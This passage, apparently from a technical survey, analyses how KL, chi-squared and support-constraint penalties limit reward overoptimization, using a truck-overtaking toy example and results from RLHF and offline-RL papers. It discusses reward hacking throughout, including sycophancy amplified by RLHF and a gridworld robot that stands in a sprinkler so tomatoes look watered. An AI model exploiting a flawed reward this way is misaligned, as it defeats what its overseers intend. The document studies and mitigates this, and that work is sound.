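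Under this formula, an action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its learned reward. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged because the constant cancels in $Z_\beta$, so the offset problem that affects TD3+BC doesn't arise. The scale of the rewards still matters, because multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

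### The tilted policy as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, and the tilted policy is the posterior. The evidence is the assumption that the chosen action is optimal. After all rewards are shifted to zero or below, the likelihood of this evidence given action $a$ is $\exp(\hat R(a)/\beta)$.

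For the truck driver at $\beta=2$, the evidence favors overtaking on the blind bend (C) over staying behind (A) by a factor of $e^{(5-1)/2}\approx7.4$. The prior favors A by a factor of 700, so the posterior still favors A by a factor of about 95.

This reading explains why the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward. Without it, the optimal language model produces only the highest-scoring text, and Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody wants that even if the text really is the best one. But the Bayesian reading doesn't make the policy cautious about the reward. The update takes $\hat R$ at face value, and the obvious way of adding uncertainty makes matters worse. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that averaging the likelihood over possible rewards is equivalent to using the single reward

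$$\tilde R=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big],$$

which is never below the mean. Suppose a learner thinks C is equally likely to be worth 5 or −10. The mean is −2.5, but at $\beta=2$ the learner would treat C as worth about 3.6.

### The truck example at different strengths

The learned and true rewards agree on A and on overtaking in a clear stretch (B), at 1 and 2, but C has a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of −10. Tilting the demonstrator's probabilities gives these policies:

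| $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 | 1.303 | 1.288 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.342 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.411 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.519 | 0.035 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.375 | 0.506 | 3.0 | 3.40 | −4.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 6.9 | 4.99 | −9.98 |

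The learned reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward rises at first, because the gain from moving from A to B outweighs the loss from C. It peaks at about 1.343 near $\beta=2.05$, drops below the demonstrator's 1.288 near $\beta=1.26$, and then collapses.

A strong enough penalty prevents exploitation here and leaves a small improvement of 0.055, about 8% of what the driver could gain by always choosing B. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5, a factor of four too low, causes a loss about 100 times as large as the gain from the best setting. The policy shifts from improvement to exploitation at a KL of only about 0.11.

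### When the first step helps

Write $t=1/\beta$, so that $t=0$ is the reference policy and a larger $t$ means more optimization. Differentiating the tilted policy gives $d\pi_t(a)/dt=\pi_t(a)\,(\hat R(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat R])$. Probability flows toward actions whose learned reward is above the current average. Multiplying by the true reward and summing over actions gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[R]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_t}(R,\hat R).$$

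At $t=0$ the covariance is computed under the reference policy, so the first small step away from the reference raises the true reward if the learned and true rewards are positively correlated on the reference's behavior, and lowers it if the correlation is negative. For the truck driver the covariance is 0.168 and the correlation is 0.61, so the first step raises the true reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version for steps of any size. For any measured behavior $g$, the total change is

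$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{\hat R/\beta}\big)}{Z_\beta}.$$

They use it to study how often a language model agrees with a user's false belief. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states the same identity with the true reward in place of $g$. A good start guarantees little because the exponential makes the highest learned rewards dominate the covariance as $\beta$ falls. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare outputs with extreme rewards can reverse the sign of the covariance.

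The derivative also shows where the peak is. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that at any strength the derivative is a covariance under the current tilted policy. In the truck example, this covariance reaches zero at $\beta\approx2.05$ and is about −1.1 at $\beta=1$. The learned reward has no such peak because its derivative is $\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_t}(\hat R)$, which cannot be negative.

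Positive correlation is easy to misjudge, partly because it has to hold among the actions available in a given state. Shapira and colleagues compute a covariance for each prompt and then average over prompts. A learned reward that correctly rates quiet roads above busy ones, but misranks the maneuvers on each, could correlate well with the true reward over a whole dataset and still make every decision worse.

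The other reason is that rare actions can determine the sign of the covariance. If overtaking on the blind bend had a true reward of −60 instead of −10, the covariance under the demonstrator would be −0.017, and even the smallest step away from the demonstrator would do harm. A sample of recordings without C would put the covariance at about 0.21 in both cases, even if experts labeled it with true rewards. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a similar case, where a surrogate reward overrates a set of bad outputs that together have probability $\epsilon$ under the reference. They prove that repairing the reward with labels on the reference's outputs can take on the order of $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels as labeling samples from a distribution designed to cover the policies that optimization might produce.

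An early fall does occur in practice. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained for legal reasoning on a proxy score that stayed nearly uncorrelated with the true reward during training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The size of the fall is uncertain because the test had only 84 questions, but the KL at step 45 was only about 0.007, so a small KL evidently did not ensure safety.

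### Rare actions and common actions

The penalty mainly prevents large increases in the probability of rare actions. If the policy always takes an action that the demonstrator takes with probability $p$, its KL divergence from the demonstrator is $\log(1/p)$. This is 6.9 for an action the demonstrator takes once in a thousand times, but only 0.69 for one it takes half of the time.

The penalty limits exploitation much less among common actions. In *GARDO*, a method for training image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the tilting formula to show that the odds between two outputs are the odds under the reference multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first output's learned reward minus the second's. If the reference gives the two outputs equal probability, the one with the higher learned reward becomes more likely. Suppose the truck driver leaves a short gap half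 of the time and a long gap the other half. The true reward is 1 higher for the long gap, but the learned reward is 1 higher for the short one. The policy leaves a short gap 62% of the time at $\beta=2$ and 73% of the time at $\beta=1$. The covariance between the true and learned rewards is negative from the start, so no finite $\beta$ improves on the demonstrator, and a stronger penalty reduces the error only by reducing everything the policy learns from the reward.

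The same thing happens with answer length in language models, where reward models trained on human preferences tend to overrate long answers. Long answers are common under the reference policy, so the penalty does little to discourage them. *ODIN* (2024) found that a larger $\beta$ prevented excessive growth in length but also kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered its win score against that starting point.

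The KL penalty gives only limited protection against rare actions, because an action's odds are proportional to its reference probability but grow exponentially with its learned reward. A learned reward only $\beta\log10\approx2.3\beta$ higher makes up for an action being ten times rarer. C becomes the driver's most likely action once $\beta$ falls below about 0.53. A chi-squared penalty grows much faster with the probability ratio, so it resists such jumps more strongly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference.

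### The measured curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurement of the rise and fall. The rewards were learned from comparisons, not demonstrations, although the starting policies were language models fine-tuned to imitate human demonstrations.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because measuring true human preference at every stage of training would have been too expensive. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

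They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; its KL is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score relative to the starting policy followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small steps.

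The covariance argument helps explain the square root. For a small tilt the true reward rises by about $\operatorname{Cov}(R,\hat R)/\beta$, and the KL is about $\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain}\approx\rho\,\sigma_R\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The gain therefore starts out proportional to $d$.

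The later fall needs a different explanation. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, and the gold score were also normal, the covariance would stay the same at every tilt and the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where the proxy is less closely related to the gold score.

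The fitted formulas also show that the gold score peaks before reward exploitation begins, which is when the score falls below that of the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$ and exploitation begins at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and exploitation begins at $e\approx2.7$ times that distance. In terms of KL, those factors are 4 and about 7.4. The truck example has a similar gap, with its peak at a KL of 0.033 and exploitation from about 0.11.

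The experiments are weaker evidence for the penalty itself than people often assume. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of reinforcement learning runs. In that group, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL. Theory predicts this, because tilted policies achieve the best possible trade-off between learned reward and KL, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, but that result does not cover the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding about the penalty may be sensitive to training settings.

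### What later work has changed

The exact formulas now seem less important than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods' results well too, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

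Besides a rise followed by a fall, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists three other possible curves: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a rise. The paper's theorem that the curve turns at most once is too strong. If the true reward goes up and down several times as the learned reward increases, the curve can have several peaks, and someone who stops at the first decline may miss a better policy.

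Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores but could not find a clean law for the relationship. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one for an idealized case with independent, normally distributed true rewards. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$. The $\log M$ limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and picking the best of that many random draws gains only about $\sqrt{\log M}$. Moving the policy past a KL of about $\log M$ brings no benefit and risks exploitation, so ten times as much data raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3.

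Aouad and colleagues tested how this law depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, both for best-of-$n$ and for tilted policies, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well. No one can convert a number of recorded drives into an equivalent number of comparisons.

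Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed dataset did not determine how well it held up under optimization. This revises weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that two proxies with equal error on held-out data would withstand optimization equally well. They trained language models to judge creative writing, some by writing out their reasoning before the verdict and others by answering directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on fixed data at every size, but policies optimized against the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. For a reward inferred from demonstrations, accuracy on the recordings is often the only check available,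 and it may not show how well the reward will hold up under optimization.

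## Should closeness be measured on the actions taken or on the states reached?

The truck driver makes a single decision, so a penalty on the policy's actions covers everything the policy does. In a longer task, actions also determine which states come next. The penalties described so far add up differences between action probabilities, so a state the demonstrator never reaches adds nothing to the penalty if the policy acts there as the reference would. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a penalty should instead compare occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions that the two policies visit.

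### How small changes in action compound

In their insulin-dosing simulator example, a policy trained under an action penalty tends to save money by giving slightly less insulin than the reference. The shortfall builds up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. The penalty measures only the small difference in doses, not the glucose level that results.

In a simpler, made-up case, a patient starts out healthy, and at each step the reference policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that leaves the patient ill for good. A second policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 while the patient is healthy and zero once the patient is ill. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time spent ill is 50% under the reference and 66% under the second policy. If the chances are instead 0.1% and 0.2%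 and the discount factor is 0.999, the KL while healthy falls to 0.0004, but the shares stay close to 50% and 66%. The chi-squared divergence between the distributions of states visited is 0.11 in both settings.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) bounds how much return a policy can lose by imitating an expert imperfectly. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by a KL of at most $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, the imitator's total return can fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. If their state-action distributions differ by at most $\epsilon$, the shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the multipliers on $\sqrt\epsilon$ are 10,000 and 100. These are worst-case bounds, and the choice of distance may matter much less where later actions correct earlier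 ones.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues first define what makes a learned reward $\hat R$ a reasonable stand-in for the true reward $R$. It must correlate with $R$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\hat R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0.$$

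Here $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's occupancy measure, and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over it, so $r$ is an ordinary correlation coefficient. Under this definition, $\hat R$ can be arbitrarily wrong in places the reference policy never visits.

Their main theorem then states that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

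$$\text{where}\quad \chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can observe, measured in standard deviations. The first term on the right is the improvement in learned reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference, and it shrinks to zero as $r$ approaches 1. If the right side is positive, the policy is better than the reference. The theorem applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference visits at least occasionally.

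The proof is short. Write $Z$ and $\hat Z$ for the true and learned rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The leftover $\hat Z-rZ$ is the part of the learned reward that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference, its mean is 0 and its variance is $1-r^2$. Under the new policy, its mean is

$$\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})(\hat Z-rZ)\ \le\ \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})},$$

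by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two factors. But that mean is also the learned gain minus $r$ times the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right side is never more than $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, because how far the policy moves limits the learned gain. This maximum increases with $r$, so a worse learned reward lowers the best possible guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$.

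Almost no penalty on actions alone has such a guarantee. The impossibility result covers every $f$-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of an $f$-divergence. For each of these penalties and each $r$, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment much like the made-up patient above. Its learned reward wrongly ranks ill above healthy but is right about enough other states to have correlation $r$. In this environment, a policy that doubles the chance of the bad action improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward. As the horizon gets longer, the penalty for doubling that chance goes to zero, but the damage does not.

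Once an action penalty is fixed, an environment can be chosen to defeat it. In any one environment, a heavy enough penalty can still prevent exploitation, but how heavy it must be depends on how long mistakes last.

### Checking the bound on the truck driver

In the truck example, the action and occupancy distances are the same because there is only one decision. Under the demonstrator, the learned reward has a standard deviation of 0.47, the true reward has one of 0.58, and their correlation is 0.61. The KL-penalized policy at $\beta=2$ has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 0.088 from the demonstrator and raises the learned reward by 0.132. The theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.043, and it actually rises by 0.055. At $\beta=1$ the bound is −0.17, and the true reward falls by 0.15. The bound is fairly tight here, but computing it required the true rewards.

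Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper version by finding the worst true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the learned one. If $g$ is the learned gain in standard deviations, the true gain in standard deviations is at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

At $\beta=2$ this gives 0.055, which equals the actual gain. The match is partly an accident of having three actions, because only two true rewards (up to offset and scale) have the required correlation, and the example uses the worse one. With thousands of states, the worst-case gain would usually be lower than the actual gain.

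### Chi-squared against KL

Chi-squared penalizes actions the driver rarely takes far more heavily than KL does. A policy that always overtakes on the blind bend (C) has a KL of 6.9 from the driver but a $\chi^2$ of 999.

The choice also changes the shape of the best policy. Instead of the exponential multiplier that a KL penalty produces, a chi-squared penalty gives each reference probability a linear one:

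$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\max\{0,\ 1+s\,(\hat R(a)-c)\},$$

where $s$ grows as the constraint loosens and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Until some action's multiplier reaches zero, $c$ is just the reference's average learned reward, and the true reward is exactly

$$J(\pi,R)=J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)+s\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(R,\hat R).$$

This is a straight line with slope 0.168, the same slope as under the demonstrator. Under exponential tilting, the slope turns negative as C becomes dominant.

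So the true reward rises until $s\approx3.3$, where the probability of staying behind the truck (A) reaches zero. The policy then overtakes in a clear stretch (B) 98.7% of the time and takes C 1.3% of the time, for a true reward of about 1.84. This achieves 78% of what the driver could gain by always choosing B. The exponential form peaks near 1.34, achieving 8% of that gain. Beyond $s\approx3.3$, loosening the constraint only moves probability from B to C, and the true reward falls.

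The policy that earns 1.84 has a KL of 1.21 from the driver. An exponentially tilted policy with the same KL takes C 22% of the time and has a true reward of about −0.85. KL alone is therefore a weak measure of how safe a policy is.

Linear reweighting does not help when the covariance under the reference is negative, because the straight line then slopes downward from the start.

There is also a more general argument for chi-squared. Suppose the learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ under the reference. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that a squared-error guarantee extends to another policy if the bound is multiplied by $1+\chi^2$, in the notation used here. For the truck driver, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.225. For a policy that always takes C, the factor is 1,000, so the bound on squared error is 225. The actual error on C is 15, and its square equals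 the bound.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this factor is unavoidable for methods that choose among a language model's answers using an imperfect reward. Every such method has cases where it falls short of a good comparison policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the comparison policy's distance from the reference. Their own sampling method, built around a chi-squared penalty, matches this limit up to a constant. On grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward model learned from comparisons, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ sampling rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the accuracy of their method leveled off.

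Practice has not followed the theory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, and alternatives have tended to appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

### Estimating the distance with a discriminator

A policy network outputs its action probabilities, so an action penalty is easy to compute. Nobody can read an occupancy measure off a network. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference's. Its output $d(s,a)$ minimizes

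$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big],$$

and the exact minimizer is $d=\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}})$. Exponentiating gives the ratio that $\chi^2$ requires.

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps. It runs both policies, trains the discriminator on the results, replaces the reward with

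$$R'(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)},$$

and updates the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the charge is part of the reward, it counts against the earlier actions that led to an unfamiliar state. In the insulin case, a slightly small dose now costs something if it leads to abnormal glucose later. The exponential makes training fragile, so the algorithm clips the charge and ignores the most extreme 1% at each end when it estimates $\chi^2$. Without clipping, training crashed.

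ORPO can use recordings for the reference policy, but it needs live runs of the new policy, which a learner with only a fixed dataset doesn't have. *DualDICE* (2019) estimates the same kind of ratio from recorded transitions and a sample of starting states. It fits a function of state and action. The ratio is the function's current value minus its discounted expected value one step later under the new policy. This might make an offline version of the penalty possible, but the estimate covers only what the dataset contains.

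The discriminator's accuracy is in some doubt. Laidlaw and colleagues found that its output matched exact ratios well in the glucose simulator. Liu and colleagues report that the original ORPO code gives the discriminator too few updates per round, and that the resulting policies still visit states and actions the reference never does. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced those visits. Their bound on the ratio's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

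### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on actions, on states, and on state-action pairs. They trained each combination at a range of penalty weights, with five random seeds per weight. The table lists the median true reward at each method's best weight. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato gridworld |
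|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
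| Chi-squared on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the hand-written reward omits their political downsides. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

The best occupancy penalty closed about 84% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic, 86% in glucose monitoring and 21% in pandemic control. In the gridworld it beat the policy trained on the true reward, so that policy was evidently not optimal. The low pandemic figure suggests that the best policies there behave very differently from the reference, and that a constraint that prevents exploitation also rules them out.

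The best action penalty captured 73% in traffic, under 1% in pandemic control and nothing in glucose monitoring. The glucose result is the strongest evidence for measuring states. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 KL weights, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, and seven chi-squared weights, and no action penalty reached the reference's true reward. The evidence from traffic is weaker because the gap between −1.15 and −1.29 is small, and the best occupancy penalty was chosen from four variants while the best action penalty was chosen from two.

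Chi-squared did better than KL in all four environments when both measured state-action pairs. When they measured only states, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic environments, though its traffic results varied greatly between seeds.

The language-model experiment has no occupancy results because the two kinds of distance are the same there. Each text can arise from only one sequence of words, so any difference in the states reached is also a difference in the actions taken. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two distances to diverge once models hold long conversations or use tools. In the language-model experiment, training with a chi-squared penalty beat the reference at five consecutive weights, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while training with a KL penalty did so at only two. Even at the best KL weight, one of the five seeds ended in exploitation, and the resulting policy won 12% of comparisons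 against the reference.

These rewards were mostly hand-written, none came from demonstrations, and every policy trained through live interaction. The reference policies are closer to what a learner has when it starts from recordings. They were cloned from a driving model in the traffic task, a standard insulin controller in the glucose task, and a mix of government and hand-designed lockdown strategies in the pandemic task.

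### What the guarantee depends on

The bound requires $r$, which nobody can compute without true rewards for the reference's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference is at most $\epsilon\sigma_R^2$, then $r\ge1-\epsilon$. This helps when people rate behavior and the reward model fits the ratings. Inverse reinforcement learning uses no observed reward values, so this error can't be measured there.

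Demonstrations do not determine $r$, even indirectly. Adding the undetectable term $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]$ to a learned reward leaves every policy's learned gain unchanged, but it changes the reward's value at individual steps, which changes $\sigma_{\hat R}$ and $r$. Two rewards that cannot be distinguished using any recording can therefore have different guarantees.

The reference must also cover whatever the new policy visits. If it doesn't, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A neural network clone usually meets this condition formally because it gives every action some probability, but its probabilities for actions nobody recorded are guesses. Even with full coverage, the bound may not help improve the policy. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a covered policy is better than the reference on both rewards,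 yet no policy makes the bound positive.

The results in the table depend on true rewards in another way, because Laidlaw and colleagues used them to pick the best penalty weights. Liu and colleagues object that this is infeasible in practice. The choice of weight matters a great deal. In the traffic environment, dividing the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs by four lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35. The theorem implies a weight, $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which leads to a true reward of about 1.81 for the truck driver, but computing it requires $r$, which is unknown.

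A heavy weight was not always safe either. In glucose monitoring, the heaviest chi-squared weight on state-action pairs was at least as large as the theorem requires for every $r$. With that weight, an exact solution that stayed within the reference's coverage would have scored at least −72.6, the reference's own score. The trained policies had a median of −113.3, so the guarantee must have failed because of errors in training or in the discriminator, or because the policies went outside that coverage.

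Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank a good policy above both a safe reference policy and an exploiting policy. They trained all three in each of four gridworlds with hand-written rewards, using the true reward for the good policy. The weight has to be low enough for the good policy to beat the reference and high enough for it to beat the exploiting policy. If the good policy also moves far from the reference, no weight meets both conditions. In one gridworld they never found a suitable weight. In the other three, the share of seeds with one ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the divergence and on how they added randomness to the policies.

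This test ranks three given policies, but an optimizer could find a fourth that does better than the reference. Still, the two papers report opposite results on the tomato gridworld. Laidlaw and colleagues found a large gain, while Opryshko and colleagues found a workable weight in at most 30% of seeds. The reference policies may explain the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and made it act at random 10% of the time. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a version of the task with nothing to exploit, and it may have included less of the behavior a better policy needs.

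## What changes when only the demonstrator's support is binding?

A good policy can be far from its demonstrator just because it always takes an action that the demonstrator takes only sometimes. The driver behind the slow truck would do best to overtake in a clear stretch (B) every time. That policy has a KL divergence of 1.2 from the driver, about eleven times the distance at which the KL-penalized policy starts to exploit the learned reward. A support constraint does not depend on how often the demonstrator takes each action. The policy may take any action that the demonstrator plausibly takes, as often as the learned reward favors it, but no others.

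Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, define the rule with a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\le\epsilon.$$

One objection to matching the demonstrator's action frequencies is that a policy that stays close to a nearly random demonstrator must also act nearly at random, even when the data are good enough to learn a much better policy.

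In the truck example, everything depends on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Actions allowed | Policy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | A, B, C | Always C | −10 |
| 0.001 up to 0.299 | A, B | Always B | 2 |
| 0.299 up to 0.70 | A | Always A | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the policy always picks B and earns 2.0, the most any policy could earn. With no threshold, overtaking on the blind bend (C) counts as supported because the driver does it once in a thousand times, so the policy chooses it and earns −10. Once the threshold excludes C, C's learned reward has no effect, whether it is 5 or 5,000. Safety depends entirely on the threshold because nothing else keeps the policy from choosing C.

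Raising the threshold leads the policy to always take the demonstrator's most common action, staying behind the truck (A), whereas raising a KL penalty returns it to the demonstrator's behavior. Always choosing A earns less than the driver's 1.288.

The support constraint also depends heavily on the cloned policy's probability estimates. Suppose the clone overestimates the probability of C, giving it 0.02 instead of 0.001. A KL penalty on C would only get weaker, but a support constraint with a threshold of 0.01 would switch from forbidding C to allowing it without penalty.

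A support constraint gives no protection against errors in the learned reward among common actions. In the example of the short and long gaps, the KL-penalized policy at $\beta=1$ chooses the short gap, which the learned reward wrongly scores higher, 73% of the time. The support-constrained policy chooses it every time.

### Candidates, samples and densities

Three algorithms from offline reinforcement learning enforce the constraint in different ways. Their published tests also use the true reward.

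*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). BCQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder to generate actions similar to those recorded in a given state, then samples $n$ candidates from it. A second network adjusts each candidate by at most $\Phi$, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, this is roughly cloning. With very many candidates and a very wide adjustment range, it approaches unconstrained Q-learning.

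The number of candidates, $n$, sets a soft threshold on how rare an action can be and still be considered, since an action with probability $p$ appears among them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose the generator copies the truck driver exactly and the policy picks the candidate with the highest learned reward. With 10 candidates, C appears 1% of the time and the true reward is about 1.85. With 100, C appears 9.5% of the time and the true reward is 0.86. The policy does worse than the driver once $n$ passes about 60. Sampling more candidates therefore loosens the constraint, which is easy to overlook because $n$ seems to control only search quality.

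Fujimoto and colleagues prove a guarantee for a tabular version that allows only recorded state-action pairs. If the environment is deterministic and the dataset consists of whole trajectories, the algorithm finds the best policy that uses only those pairs, and from any recorded state it does at least as well as the demonstrator. The theorem holds for every reward function, including a wrong one. With a learned reward, the guarantee applies to the learned return, so a single recording of C is enough for the algorithm to lead the policy to C.

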